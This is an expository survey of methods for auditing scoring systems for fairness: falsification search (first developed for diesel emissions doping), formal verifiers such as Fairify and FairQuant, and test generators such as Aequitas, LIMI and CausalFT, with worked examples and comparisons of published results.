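The search method comes from research on diesel emissions. In *On the Detection of Doped Software by Falsification*, Biewer and Hermanns (2022) combined existing search techniques with the theory of software doping. They wanted to save time and money in tests on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive in a laboratory. Their prototype searches for a way of driving that makes a car break a rule.

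At the time of the scandal, the official European test was a fixed speed profile lasting 1,180 seconds. Under the rule, if a drive stays within 15 km/h of this profile throughout, the car's average nitrogen oxide emissions may differ from those in the official test only by a set tolerance. The search generates other profiles to compare with the official one.

A search takes several hundred steps or more, and on a real car somebody would have to drive every profile. Biewer and colleagues therefore searched a simple model of each car. They used the cars' own sensors to record road drives with two Audi A6 diesels, one admitted in 2020 and the other in 2021. The model predicts the emissions at a given speed and acceleration by averaging the emissions in all recorded seconds when the car was within 2 km/h of that speed and 2 m/s² of that acceleration. The tolerance for each car is the legal limit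 for road tests minus the one for laboratory tests, which is 168 − 80 = 88 mg/km for the older car and 120 − 80 = 40 mg/km for the newer one.

The search could take up to 3,000 steps. These are the results, in milligrams per kilometre:

| | 2020 car | 2021 car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted emissions on the official profile | 86 | 9 |
| Tolerance | 88 | 40 |
| Predicted emissions on the worst profile found | 182 | 11 |
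| Score (tolerance minus difference) | −8 | 38 |

The older car therefore breaks the rule in the model. For the newer car, the search found no violation in 100 separate runs. In one place, Biewer and colleagues give the older car's baseline as 84 instead of 86, and Biewer's doctoral thesis, *Software Doping* (2023), has the same inconsistency. Only 86 gives the reported score of −8, but 182 is above the limit with either baseline.

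All these figures are predictions, and Biewer and colleagues left it to future work to drive the two profiles with a real car. The model also cannot show whether the older car cheats in the official test. It predicts emissions only from the speed and acceleration at each moment, so it cannot represent software that recognises the test, and all its data come from the road. The experiment shows that the search can find a bad profile in a model. One of the road drives is better evidence against the older car. According to Biewer, that drive met all the conditions of an official road test, and the car emitted 215 mg/km, over its limit of 168.

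The result for the newer car depends on which drives went into the model. Biewer recorded four drives with this car but left one out because its emissions were 101 mg/km, compared with 23 to 30 on the others. The car was cleaning its exhaust filter during that drive, though he was not certain that this caused the higher emissions. If he had included that drive, the model would probably have predicted higher emissions, and the search might have found a worse profile. An auditor who uses past data to model a scoring system also has to decide whether to include unusual cases, which may be the ones that matter.

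Auditors who can send a scoring system only a few queries could still benefit from searching a model of it. Biewer and colleagues propose a cycle for machines such as cars, in which a tester records the system in ordinary use, trains a model on the recordings, searches the model for a violation, and tries the result on the real system. If the real system does not behave as predicted, the tester uses the new data to improve the model and repeats the cycle. An auditor could likewise train a copy of the admissions program on past scores and search the copy for a violation. Finding one would not prove that the program itself has the same violation, but the auditor would need only two queries to check.

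### Choosing a contract and disclosing the results

Cars are easier to test in this way than systems that score people, because speed and emissions have standard units and the legal limits suggest a tolerance. For systems that score people, Biewer and colleagues say there are no default distance functions and no default f, and they describe the search for suitable contracts as an open research problem. They recommend no values because the systems are still too diverse.

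As with the constant L, a more generous f can make a violation disappear. If the factor for John and Synclair were six instead of four, the pair would pass, and the search could not reveal that the limit was too loose. A developer could therefore get a good result by choosing a lenient contract, without changing the system. Biewer and colleagues place the duty to find morally acceptable values partly on developers and partly on those who can enforce such values, such as public authorities and certifiers.

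Biewer and colleagues suggest that it may be reasonable to limit applicants' access to the results, because applicants could use the synthetic counterparts to adjust their own records and get a better score. The risk depends on how easily applicants can change the inputs. They can't change the rank of their university, but they might resit a test if they knew that one more mark would take them past a jump in the score, and they could easily reword a CV. Applicants with the time and money to make such changes would gain most, which would introduce a new unfairness.

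But if Alexa never learns about Syntbad, she has to rely on Unica to notice and correct the problem. She also loses evidence she might need to prove discrimination, a legal use that Biewer and colleagues propose for monitoring. The university could give her the result after the admissions round ends, when she can no longer change her application. Next year's applicants could still learn from it, unless the university had corrected the fault by then.

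### Whether people can use the alarms

The method depends on Unica's ability to make sense of what the monitor finds. Biewer and colleagues expect the monitor to improve her awareness of the situation. At the least, an alarm alerts her to a score that needs checking, and with experience she may learn to predict which applicants the program will treat unfairly. They also expect her to get better at judging when to rely on the program. They base these expectations on general psychological theories about how people work with automated systems, and they call for studies to test them. In the experiments they planned, people would make hiring decisions with and without the monitor.

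*Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) evaluates a different tool, FairAware, a dashboard that presents fairness measures to users without technical training. The researchers designed it with people in human resources, then tested it with 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. Participants already familiar with the subject tended to think they understood the measures, but how well participants thought they understood was only weakly related to how well they did. The employees judged their own understanding no more accurately than the job seekers did.

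The participants also had to identify a group that the system treated unfairly. Only the time they spent, not their understanding of the measures, predicted whether they got it right. This is a correlation among 70 people, so it does not prove that a hurried person would do better with more time. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* still recommends treating an assessment from a single session as preliminary. It also argues that a confident user who reads the screen quickly without understanding the measures does not provide the meaningful human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires.

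FairnessMonitor may be easier to understand than FairAware. It presents one applicant and one counterpart, so anyone can see without a statistical measure that two nearly identical records have very different scores. The hard part is finding out why. If that took Unica an hour per alarm and the monitor raised an alarm for 5% of the applicants, she would have 205 alarms to investigate, or about five weeks of full-time work. She would probably start to hurry, and the FairAware results give some reason to worry about that.

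An employer could divide the work between Unica and a technician. In the hiring example in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a technician monitors the whole system on a dashboard with several fairness measures. In a similar arrangement, Unica would deal with each alarm, and the technician would check whether the alarms mostly concerned graduates of certain universities. Alexa's case would then not depend entirely on Unica thinking to look up who studies at those universities.

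To measure how well people spot unfair outputs, researchers need to know which outputs are unfair. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, casts doubt on whether there is always a stable answer. Under the Act, providers tell the organisations that use their systems how well the systems should perform. But the people who oversee the systems must also protect fundamental rights, and the paper raises the question of whether the provider's interpretation of fairness would bind them. A fairness contract makes an interpretation explicit but doesn't settle whose interpretation it should be. If the provider wrote the contract and Unica dismisses an alarm, she may have made a mistake or applied a better standard.

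This also makes it hard to tell whether she trusts the system too much, a tendency known as automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* concludes that expert testimony seems to be the only workable way to prove automation bias for now. In an experiment, researchers can avoid part of this difficulty by building a known bias into a simulated system. They can then count how many unfair scores participants miss and how many fair scores they wrongly overturn. They need both counts because a monitor that made people suspicious of every score would lead them to miss fewer unfair scores but overturn more fair ones.

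## Formal proofs of fairness over the whole input domain

FairnessMonitor can find a violation but cannot prove that there are none. A formal verifier is a program that can sometimes prove this by analyzing a system's parameters mathematically instead of trying inputs one at a time, so it needs white-box access.

Most fairness verifiers look for a *discriminatory pair*, two inputs that differ only in a protected attribute but receive different decisions. To prove that a domain contains none, a verifier must show that changing the protected attribute never changes the decision, whatever values the other features have.

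If a program doesn't take the protected attribute as an input, the proof is immediate and nearly worthless. Unica's admissions program would pass even if it marked down every graduate of a university with many students of colour. A model that does take the attribute as an input can still fail, even if the attribute was hidden during training. John and colleagues trained some models with the protected attribute set to zero in every training record. The verifier proved all four linear models fair, but two of the four models that score a record by its distance from the training records had discriminatory pairs, because the attribute's real value affected those distances when the models were used.

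### Bounds, boxes and a solver

Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Fairify*, describe a method for neural networks that developers have already trained. A neural network consists of units called neurons. In the networks they study, each neuron in the inner layers adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The method has five steps:

1. Set a lower and an upper bound for each feature. Biswas and Rajan take these from the training data, for example 1 to 100 for weekly working hours.
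2. Split the domain into boxes. A box is a range for each feature, such as ages 80 to 89 with 51 to 60 working hours. Each box keeps the full range of the protected attribute, so that both members of a pair fall in the same box.
3. Simplify the network for each box. In a small box, many neurons always output zero, and the verifier can remove them without changing any decision.
4. Ask a solver for a discriminatory pair in the box. The solver is a program that works out whether a set of equations and inequalities has a solution. It receives two copies of the network and looks for two records that agree on every unprotected feature, differ in the protected attribute and get different decisions.
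5. Record the result. If the solver proves that no such pair exists, the box is certified. If it finds one, the box is violated. If it runs out of time, the box is undecided.

The network is proven fair only if every box is certified. A single violated box proves that it is unfair.

A tiny hiring network from Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, shows how bounds and splitting work. It uses two ordinary features, an interview score m from 1 to 5 and years of experience e from 0 to 5, and one protected attribute, sex, where s is 0 for a woman and 1 for a man. The domain has 60 inputs, or 30 pairs. The network computes

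h₁ = max(0, 2m + 0.5s + 1.2e)

h₂ = max(0, −0.2m + 0.7s + 0.4e)

score = 0.2h₁ − h₂

and accepts anyone whose score is above zero.

Over the whole domain, FairQuant's bounds are −0.2 to 2.64 for women and −0.8 to 2.37 for men. Both ranges include zero, so the network might accept or reject members of either group, and the verifier splits the domain. For interview scores of 4 and 5, the lower bounds are 1.49 for women and 1.00 for men. The network accepts all of these applicants, so the verifier certifies the box, which holds 12 of the 30 pairs. Working out the other boxes by hand gives this result:

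| Interview score | Years | Women's scores | Men's scores | Pairs | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4–5 | 0–5 | 1.60 to 2.52 | 1.00 to 2.24 | 12 | Certified |
| 3 | 0–5 | 1.00 to 1.48 | 0.40 to 1.20 | 6 | Certified |
| 2 | 0–3 | 0.72 to 1.04 | 0.12 to 0.60 | 4 | Certified |
| 2 | 4–5 | 0.40 to 0.56 | −0.20 to −0.04 | 2 | Violated |
| 1 | 0–3 | 0.12 to 0.44 | −0.48 to 0.00 | 4 | Violated |
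| 1 | 4–5 | −0.20 to −0.04 | −0.80 to −0.64 | 2 | Certified |

The network is therefore fair on 24 pairs and unfair on six. In each of the six, it rejects a man but would accept a woman with the same record. The last box counts as fair because the network rejects everyone in it.

Loose bounds can leave a fair box undecided. A cruder verifier might combine the lowest possible h₁ with the highest possible h₂. For men in the first box, that gives 0.2 × 8.5 − 1.9 = −0.2, so the verifier could not certify the box. No man can have both values, because h₁ is lowest with no experience and h₂ is highest with five years of it. FairQuant avoids much of this problem by carrying formulas in m and e through the network instead of plain numbers.

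### What verifiers have managed so far

John and colleagues published the first verifier of this kind for machine-learning models in 2020. It handled linear models and some nonlinear ones on datasets with 8 to 20 features, and took between a tenth of a second and 78 minutes per model. They also ran a random testing program on six credit models, with 50,000 samples each, and found no discriminatory pairs. The verifier found pairs in two of the six models, one in under four minutes and the other in under ten seconds.

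Neural networks are harder because each neuron may or may not output zero, and the solver may have to consider both cases. With 100 neurons, there are about 10³⁰ combinations. Biswas and Rajan collected 25 networks with 10 to 318 neurons, trained on data about bank customers, credit applicants and incomes. A solver given each whole network and 30 hours reached an answer for only one. By dividing the inputs into boxes and simplifying the networks, Fairify found violations in 19 of the 25 within 30 minutes each. With an hour and smaller boxes, it found violations in three more, but it did not prove any of the 25 fair.

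FairQuant relies on bounds instead of a solver and splits a box only when it needs to. Kim and colleagues tested it on the same 25 networks and on seven more that predict reoffending, four of them larger than any of the 25:

| Dataset | Features | Neurons | Time | Certified | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank Marketing | 16 | 18–300 | 0.4–71 seconds | 84–96% | 4–16% |
| German Credit | 20 | 9–124 | 0.3–32 seconds | 33–99.8% | 0.2–67% |
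| Adult | 13 | 10–200 | 0.9 seconds–8 minutes | 19–91% | 9–81% |
| Compas | 6 | 24–10,000 | 0.01–101 seconds | 97–98% | 0% |

The percentages are shares of the input domain, in which every possible input counts equally, however few people it describes. The certified share is a guaranteed minimum, so the share that is actually fair may be higher.

FairQuant found discriminatory pairs in all 32 networks, yet the share it reports as violated is zero for the first three datasets because it counts a box as violated only if every pair in it is discriminatory. Fairify counts a box as violated if it contains at least one such pair. On one credit network, Fairify marked 194 of 201 boxes as violated and certified six, while FairQuant certified 58% of the domain and left the rest undecided. An auditor comparing two verification reports needs to know which definition each one uses.

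A box marked "undecided" can also contain a known violation. After FairQuant has halved the domain at least 15 times to reach a box, it tests up to ten records in it. If it finds a discriminatory pair, it stops and marks the whole box as undecided. More splitting would reduce the undecided share but take longer.

Gupta and colleagues wrote in 2025 that verifiers usually fail on networks with more than about 1,000 neurons. The Compas result in the last row of the table, for a network of 10,000 neurons, is weak evidence against that limit because the input domain seems to be small. Each discriminatory pair accounts for 0.16% of the domain, which suggests that it contains only about 625 pairs. An auditor could check them all by querying the network 1,250 times, without any proof. The size of the domain matters as well as the size of the network. The Adult networks have at most 200 neurons, but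 their domain is far larger, and FairQuant left up to 81% of it undecided.

### Decision trees and fairer training

Newer work has made more progress with tree ensembles, which add up or average the outputs of many decision trees. Developers often prefer these ensembles to neural networks for tables of data about people. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether income is below 300, so an ensemble divides the domain into boxes within which every input gets the same output. A verifier can compare whole boxes without approximating the outputs inside them.

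Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, use a solver to find pairs of boxes that contain discriminatory pairs, then add up the parts of the domain affected. Their program gives a minimum and a maximum for the share of the domain that is fair, and both are valid whenever the auditor stops it. They ran it on ensembles of 50 trees, each up to three questions deep, and report that larger ensembles were not much more accurate on their five datasets. The difficulty is the number of boxes, because fifty trees with eight endpoints each have about 10⁴⁵ combinations of endpoints, although most of these match no input.

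In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) count the boxes that contain at least one member of a discriminatory pair. They tested 3,194 problems with 10 to 100 trees, each three to six questions deep. Their count is approximate, but they state its margin of error and the probability that it falls within that margin. The count is useful for comparing two versions of a model, but gives a weaker guarantee than a proof that a box is fair.

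When "similar" includes people whose other features differ slightly, almost any useful yes-or-no system fails for some inputs, because its threshold separates similar applicants. Zhao and colleagues therefore limit their definition to inputs on which the model's confidence exceeds a chosen level. A proof under this definition gives no guarantee to borderline applicants, for whom a small bias is most likely to change the decision.

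Developers can also try to build fairness in from the start. In *Correct-By-Construction*, Zhang and Sun (2025) use Fairify to prove an untrained network fair over the whole domain, which took between 2 and 38 minutes on six datasets. They then train the network while randomly changing the protected attribute in the training records, so that it should not learn to use that attribute. Their theorem shows only that each training step preserves fairness on average, and a particular run can depart from the average. An auditor who wants a proof would therefore still have to verify the final network, although Zhang and Sun conclude that this is unnecessary.

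In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) start from records that a network treats unfairly and adjust the network until a solver can prove it fair around each of them. The proof covers every value of the protected attributes and, in one version, small changes to the other features. It doesn't cover the rest of the domain. There, they measured an average fairness improvement of 93%, compared with 73% for the best earlier method.

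A university could use the same kind of local proof for its actual applicants. The proof would establish that no record within a set distance of Leila's gets a different decision, which FairnessMonitor cannot establish. The verifier would also have less to check, because one of the two records is fixed.

### Constraints and the people they exclude

A solver can return any pair of inputs that satisfies its constraints, even one that describes no possible person. The Adult dataset records each person's education twice, as a category and as a number for the same level. There are 16 levels, so only 16 of the 256 combinations are possible, but Fairify sets separate ranges for the two features and allows all 256. At least 93.75% of this domain therefore describes people who could not exist, and a verifier could certify 90% of the domain as fair even if the network discriminated against every person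 who could.

A single constraint requiring the number to match the category would remove all these impossible records. The solver would have less to search, its counterexamples would be more believable, and it might be able to prove fairness for a network whose only violations involve impossible people. Biswas and Rajan let users restrict a query to particular ranges, for example to salespeople with at least a high-school education who work more than 50 hours a week. John and colleagues did not test the rules they suggested.

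Someone has to know these rules and write them down. A developer can see that two columns hold the same information, but only someone familiar with the 12th-ranked university would know its minimum average. A developer might also mistake a rare record for an impossible one. For example, one of Fairify's counterexamples describes an 89-year-old who works 59 hours a week.

If a constraint excludes real people, the proof no longer covers them, and the result does not show that they are missing. Suppose the employer in the hiring example believes that nobody with an interview score below 3 reaches the program, and adds this as a constraint. The verifier then certifies all 18 remaining pairs, and the employer can truthfully report that 100% of the domain is fair. If a man with a score of 2 and four years of experience later applies, the network rejects him, although it would have accepted a woman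 with the same record.

A constraint that is too loose mainly causes false alarms. An auditor should therefore leave doubtful cases in the domain, especially if the developer wrote the constraints and would benefit from a good result. The employer could also check each new applicant against the constraints. An applicant who violates one is not covered by the proof and shows that the constraint was wrong.

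Another option is to keep the domain wide and look for realistic counterexamples first. Naik and colleagues cite an earlier solver method that finds discriminatory pairs close to the real data. Such a pair is better evidence of a practical problem than one far from the data, but failing to find one proves nothing about people who are unlike those in the data.

### People who have not yet applied

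Certifying the whole input domain rules out every discriminatory pair, whereas sampling can always miss some. If an auditor tests 50,000 random records and finds no discriminatory pair, they can be 95% confident that at most about 0.006% of the domain is affected. The German Credit domain in FairQuant has more than 435 trillion inputs, so about 26 billion of them could still belong to discriminatory pairs.

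This guarantee covers next year's applicants as well as this year's, even if they come from different universities or are much older, as long as they satisfy the constraints in the proof. The guarantee lasts until somebody changes the system. If the university retrains the program on new data, the verifier has to start again.

An auditor can look for a discriminatory pair involving an existing applicant without a verifier, by changing the protected attribute in the applicant's record and querying the system once for each other value. A proof over the whole domain is most useful before launch, when there are no applicants to check. If the model is small enough, its developer can find out whether anyone within the constraints would get a different decision because of a protected attribute, and correct the model before it rejects any applicants.

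## Experiments with programs that generate test inputs

When a model is too large for a verifier, its developers can still test it. A *test generator* is a program that searches for synthetic inputs on which a system violates a fairness requirement. FairnessMonitor starts its search from a particular applicant, but most test generators look for discriminatory pairs anywhere in the domain. In *Fairness Testing*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) collected 100 papers on this kind of testing, 89% of which had appeared since 2019.

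To test a record, a generator changes the protected attribute and compares the two decisions. Generators differ mainly in how they choose the records.

### Ways of choosing records

Themis, which Galhotra, Brun and Meliou introduced in 2017, picks records at random and needs only black-box access. It is slow when violations are rare. If one record in 1,000 belongs to a discriminatory pair, Themis has to try about 1,000 records to find one. Its advantage over more efficient generators is that, if it picks every record with the same probability, the share of violations in its sample is a fair estimate of the share in the whole domain.

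Aequitas also starts with random records and black-box access. When it finds a discriminatory pair, it makes small changes to the other features and tests the new records. Models tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so the neighbours of a discriminatory record are often discriminatory too. Suppose an admissions model takes sex as an input and rejects a woman with an average of 3.40 and a test result of 70, but accepts a man with the same scores. Aequitas might next try an average of 3.41 or a test result of 71. This local search can't begin unless the random search finds a pair.

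Aggarwal and colleagues replaced the random phase with a symbolic search. Their generator, SG, fits a decision tree that approximates the system's decisions and lists the conditions along each path through the tree. One path might be "average at least 3.4, test result at least 70, university rank at most 100". A solver finds a record that meets all three conditions. SG then reverses one of them, for example by requiring a rank above 100, and solves again. This lets it reach combinations that random sampling would rarely produce. SG needs only black-box access, but its results depend on how well the tree matches the system. It is also slow, according to *Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm* (2022), which introduced a faster black-box generator called ExpGA. ExpGA picks promising starting records, then repeatedly combines and alters them.

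ADF uses gradients to search neural networks, so it needs white-box access. The gradient shows how quickly the output would change if each feature changed slightly. ADF follows it from a starting record towards the *decision boundary*, where the decision switches from no to yes. Near the boundary, altering the protected attribute is most likely to change the decision. Two later generators, EIDIG and NeuronFair, refine this search. Outside auditors rarely have access to gradients, and some models, such as random forests, don't have any.

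### Generating records that resemble real ones

These searches do not check whether a record could describe a real person. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Imitator*, give the example of a ten-year-old who gets a loan. Their own generator, LIMI, uses a generative adversarial network, which consists of two neural networks trained against each other. One turns lists of random numbers into records, and the other tries to distinguish those records from real ones. After enough training, the synthetic records resemble the real data. The lists of random numbers are points in what researchers call the *latent space*, and LIMI searches there instead of changing the features directly:

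1. Train the generative network on real data. This took 13 minutes on average.
2. Draw a million random points, turn each into a record and submit it to the system.
3. Keep the points for which the system's confidence in its decision is above 0.7. Fit a flat boundary between the accepted and rejected ones. Its equation is w·z + b = 0, where z is a point, w is a direction of length 1 and b is a number.
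4. Move each of the million points straight to this boundary. The new point is z₀ = z − (w·z + b)w.
5. Add a point on either side, z₀ + 0.3w and z₀ − 0.3w, because the system's real boundary is usually curved and may lie slightly to one side.
6. Turn the three points into records. Change the protected attribute in each and compare the decisions, stopping at the first discriminatory pair.

For example, suppose each point has only two numbers, w is (0.6, 0.8) and b is −1. The point (2, 1) is at a distance of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 − 1 = 1 from the boundary, so LIMI moves it to (1.4, 0.2). The points on either side are (1.58, 0.44) and (1.22, −0.04).

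LIMI is fast because it moves each point once instead of searching step by step. It works with black-box access, but it needs the system's confidence as well as its decisions, and real data to train the generative network. It also sends a million queries before it tests any pairs. At one query a second, an outside auditor would need almost 12 days for that step.

Xiao and colleagues compared LIMI with six other generators on datasets about income, credit, bank marketing and medical care. They tested neural networks, random forests and support vector machines, another common kind of classifier. Each generator had up to an hour, and they repeated every test five times. On average, LIMI found 9.42 times as many discriminatory pairs as the other generators and found them 8.71 times faster. These are the results for the neural networks, averaged over seven combinations of dataset and protected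 attribute:

| Generator | Access | Pairs found | Naturalness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aequitas | Black-box | 2,451 | 58% |
| SG | Black-box | 8,121 | 49% |
| ExpGA | Black-box | 49,981 | 55% |
| ADF | White-box | 7,987 | 69% |
| EIDIG | White-box | 8,222 | 69% |
| NeuronFair | White-box | 8,301 | 69% |
| LIMI | Black-box, with confidence scores and real data | 149,711 | 81% |

LIMI's lead was much smaller on random forests, where it found 10,780 pairs on average and SG found 4,881. On the random forest for medical care, they found almost the same number, 3,958 for LIMI and 3,865 for SG.

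### How to measure naturalness

*Naturalness* is how closely generated inputs match the statistical patterns of real data. Xiao and colleagues score it from 0 to 1 by comparing the generated records with the original dataset. They first compare each column. If 67% of the real records describe men but only 50% of the generated ones do, the column for sex scores 1 − 0.17 = 0.83. For a column of numbers, such as age, they find the cut-off at which the shares of real and generated records below it differ most, and subtract that difference from 1. They then compare how pairs of columns vary together, for example whether older people work shorter hours in both sets. The final score is

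naturalness = ½ × (average column score + average score for pairs of columns)

LIMI averaged 81.3% and the six other generators 61.6%, so the reported improvement of 19.65% is a difference in percentage points.

The score describes a set of records as a whole, so a few records of impossible people hardly affect it. Xiao and colleagues also score only the record that LIMI generates in each discriminatory pair, not the copy with the changed attribute. LIMI has an advantage because its generative network learned from the same dataset that serves as the standard.

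A high score may not be the right goal. Suppose that a model discriminates only against women over 60. A generator that perfectly sampled the people the model treats unfairly would produce only records of these women. Its age and sex columns would score badly, and its records would look less natural than ones that resembled the whole population.

### Causally guided changes

Du and Chen wrote CausalFT, an add-on for existing generators. They assume that a protected attribute often affects a decision together with one other feature. In the Adult income data, for example, age interacts strongly with marital status. CausalFT estimates a graph of causes and effects from the training data and picks the feature most strongly tied to the protected attribute. The generator then works with pairs of inputs that may differ in both the protected attribute and this feature, and changes only the remaining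 features.

In one case, CausalFT found a separated man and a married woman whose records otherwise matched but who got different predictions. This pair did not show that sex affected the predictions, because marital status also differed. CausalFT then searched the real test data and found a man whose record matched the woman's in everything except sex. The model also gave this man and the woman different predictions, so they were a true discriminatory pair.

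Du and Chen tried the CausalFT add-on with six generators and four models on eight datasets, using three measures of unfairness. Adding CausalFT revealed significantly more unfairness in 1,209 of 1,296 comparisons, or 93%. In one example, the number of discriminatory cases among 10,000 generated records rose from 3,020 to 3,440. They also tried choosing the second feature by correlation instead of by the causal graph. CausalFT did better in 64% of those comparisons and about equally well in another third.

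Du and Chen report that about 24% of the pairs were invalid before repair and that CausalFT repaired about 81% of those. However, their counts for each dataset and model give a lower invalid share, between 13% and 23%. "Invalid" means only that the two records differ in more than the protected attribute, so a separated man and a married woman form an invalid pair even though both are plausible people. A valid pair can still include an impossible person, a risk CausalFT reduces by counting only pairs in which at least one record comes from the real data.

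The causal graph is doubtful. For the Adult data, it has a path from age to marital status to sex, although marital status does not affect a person's sex. Du and Chen found that the graph changed little when they resampled the data, but a stable graph can still be wrong. Such an error does little harm when the graph only guides a search, because the generator checks every pair against the model. It would matter more if an auditor used the graph to infer how a woman's record would differ if she were a man.

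### Changing only the protected attribute

These generators all end with the same test, which changes only the protected attribute. Recent work still uses this test. *Fairness Invariants* (2026), for instance, applies it to every record in a dataset.

Changing one attribute can produce a contradictory record. The Adult data has a column for family relationship, whose values include "Husband" and "Wife". If a generator changes a married man's sex and nothing else, the new record describes a female husband. A model may give this record a different prediction because its training data contained nothing like it.

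In *FairLay-ML*, Yu, Carreon and colleagues (2024) checked how often this misleads a tester. They picked 100 test cases at random from the Adult data and adjusted the related features by hand. The simple test wrongly reported discrimination in 20.4% of the cases that were fair after adjustment, and missed it in 27.5% of those that were unfair. These rates fit 10 of 49 fair cases and 14 of 51 unfair ones, which would mean that about one in five of the pairs the simple test reported were false alarms.

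One false alarm concerned a Black man who worked 80 hours a week as a cleaner. The model predicted an income above $50,000 for him, but a lower one when Yu and colleagues changed his sex. When they also changed "Husband" to "Wife", the prediction went back up. The sample is small and depends on the researchers' judgement, but it shows errors in both directions, so a tester can't correct for them just by discarding some of the alarms.

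A developer can write rules to exclude obviously unrealistic inputs. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) uses a rule that a married woman cannot be a husband, but acknowledges that its changes to the inputs may still create unrealistic people.

Dahal and Kacker (2026), in *TabChange*, try to learn the connections from the data. Their program measures how much the protected attribute reveals about each of the other features. If the strongest connection is weak, it changes only the attribute. Otherwise, it uses a neural network to strip the information about the attribute from the record, then rebuilds the record with the new value and whatever other changes it needs. To check the results, Dahal and Kacker searched each dataset for rules that its records follow and counted how many of the changed records also followed them. They compared TabChange with an earlier method, CVAE, which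 always rebuilds the record:

| Dataset | Attribute | What TabChange does | TabChange: records that follow the rules | CVAE: records that follow the rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | Race | Changes only the attribute | 100% | 99.9% |
| Adult | Sex | Rebuilds the record | 99.8% | 100% |
| Compas | Race | Changes only the attribute | 100% | 99.7% |
| Compas | Sex | Changes only the attribute | 99.4% | 99.6% |
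| Credit | Age | Changes only the attribute | 43% | 79% |
| Credit | Sex | Changes only the attribute | 45% | 85% |

The simple change therefore works well on Compas and badly on Credit, even though the protected attributes in Credit are weak predictors of any other single feature. Rebuilding the Credit records kept more of them within the rules but moved them much further from the originals. For sex, the average distance was 7.47, compared with 2 for the simple change. A tester who compares two records that far apart cannot tell whether sex caused a difference in the outcome.

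The Credit results may also be too pessimistic. The dataset has only 1,000 records, so some of the rules may be coincidences.

Xiao and colleagues checked for such connections before using the simple change. They found an average correlation of 0.09 between features in the Adult data and concluded that the protected attributes were not significantly correlated with the others. But an average over many features can hide one strong connection. Dahal and Kacker found that sex and family relationship are closely connected in this dataset, as the example of the female husband suggests.

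The problem is harder with photographs because they have no column for sex. To test a smile detector, Xiao and colleagues fitted a second boundary in the latent space, between men's and women's faces, and moved each face across it. In an hour, the detector gave a different result for about 5,000 of 50,000 test cases. Chen and colleagues mention the criticism that generative networks often change other things during this kind of editing. The smile detector might be reacting to hair or make-up.

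### Features that stand in for the attribute

The simple test also misses discrimination through other features, such as the university in Alexa's case. Even if Unica's admissions program took race as an input, changing that input would leave the applicant's university the same.

Chen and colleagues contrast two definitions of fairness that treat this problem differently. *Causal fairness* requires the decision to stay the same when only the protected attribute changes. *Counterfactual fairness* requires it to stay the same when every feature that the attribute affects changes too. To test counterfactual fairness, an auditor has to know what those effects are, such as whether Leila would have gone to a different university or had a higher test result if she had been white. Her record doesn't contain this information, and experts may disagree about it.

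In a class survey by Yu and colleagues, 17 students tried to create a female counterpart for a man so that the model would reject her. Nine succeeded. Other students reviewed the counterparts and thought all of them could exist, but in half of the reviews they said the counterpart was too different from the man. They also disagreed about whether a separated person could still be a husband or wife.

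Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2020) avoid these causal questions in *FlipTest* by matching people across groups. They use optimal transport, which pairs up members of two groups so that the total difference within the pairs is as small as possible. Exact matching takes a lot of computation for large datasets, so they train a generative network to approximate it. They then look at the people who receive a different decision from their counterpart. FlipTest needs only black-box access to the system and data on both groups, and it works even if the system doesn't take the protected attribute as an input.

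Suppose three women score 62, 74 and 88 on a test, and three men score 66, 79 and 90. The best matching puts each woman with the man who has the same rank. If a program accepts everyone who scores at least 76, only the middle pair gets different decisions, with the woman rejected and the man accepted. Whether their five-point gap justifies this depends on how far the auditor trusts the test, which matching can't determine.

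*fAux*, by Castiglione, Wu and colleagues (2022), trains a second model to predict the protected attribute from the other features, then compares its gradients with those of the audited model at each person's record. If both outputs respond to the same changes in a person's features, the audited model may be using those features as a substitute for the attribute. The method creates no counterparts, so it avoids the risk of creating impossible ones.

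For example, suppose the two features are the applicant's university and test result, and the model that predicts race depends only on the university, so its gradient is (1, 0). If the admissions program's gradient at Leila's record is (0.8, 0.6), the two directions are close, with a cosine of 0.8. If the program depends only on the test result, its gradient is (0, 1) and the cosine is 0.

fAux needs gradients, so it suits developers better than outside auditors. It also gives little useful information if the second model can't predict the attribute well. Like FlipTest, it can flag a feature that an employer has good reason to use, such as a qualification that fewer women have. The simple test raises no alarm about such a feature, whether its use is justified or not.

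### What the number of pairs measures

Papers on test generators usually compare the number of discriminatory pairs they find. This number is a better measure of the generator than of the system. Monjezi, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks*, ran four generators on the same income model for 15 minutes each, with sex as the protected attribute. Although the model was equally unfair each time, Aequitas found 10,400 pairs, ADF 18,200, NeuronFair 21,600 and their own generator, DICE, 79,000.

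The choice of starting records alone can greatly change how many pairs a program finds. In *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances* (2022), only 4.1% of random starting records were discriminatory, and a better way of choosing them raised the share to 41.5%. The change also raised the average number of pairs that Aequitas found from 123 to 3,225. For sex in the Compas data, the number rose from 5 to 2,050. A developer who used the original version of Aequitas could have concluded that sex had little effect on that model's output.

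A single setting can also change how many pairs a program finds. LIMI found 38,974 pairs for sex in the Adult data when it tested only points on its boundary, and 86,065 when it also tested a point on either side. Aequitas and SG found no pairs in the support vector machine trained on the Adult data. Xiao and colleagues treat this as a failure of the test rather than evidence that the model is fair.

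Local search also inflates the number of pairs. Suppose a hiring model treats women unfairly only if they have exactly four years of experience. A generator that finds one such woman can vary her age, working hours and test result, and count each new record as another pair. One fault may then produce thousands of pairs, while a different fault that affects more people produces only a few.

Two versions of a model are easier to compare if the developer uses the same generator, settings and time limit for both. Even then, a lower count of violations could mean that they have moved to a part of the domain that the generator rarely searches.

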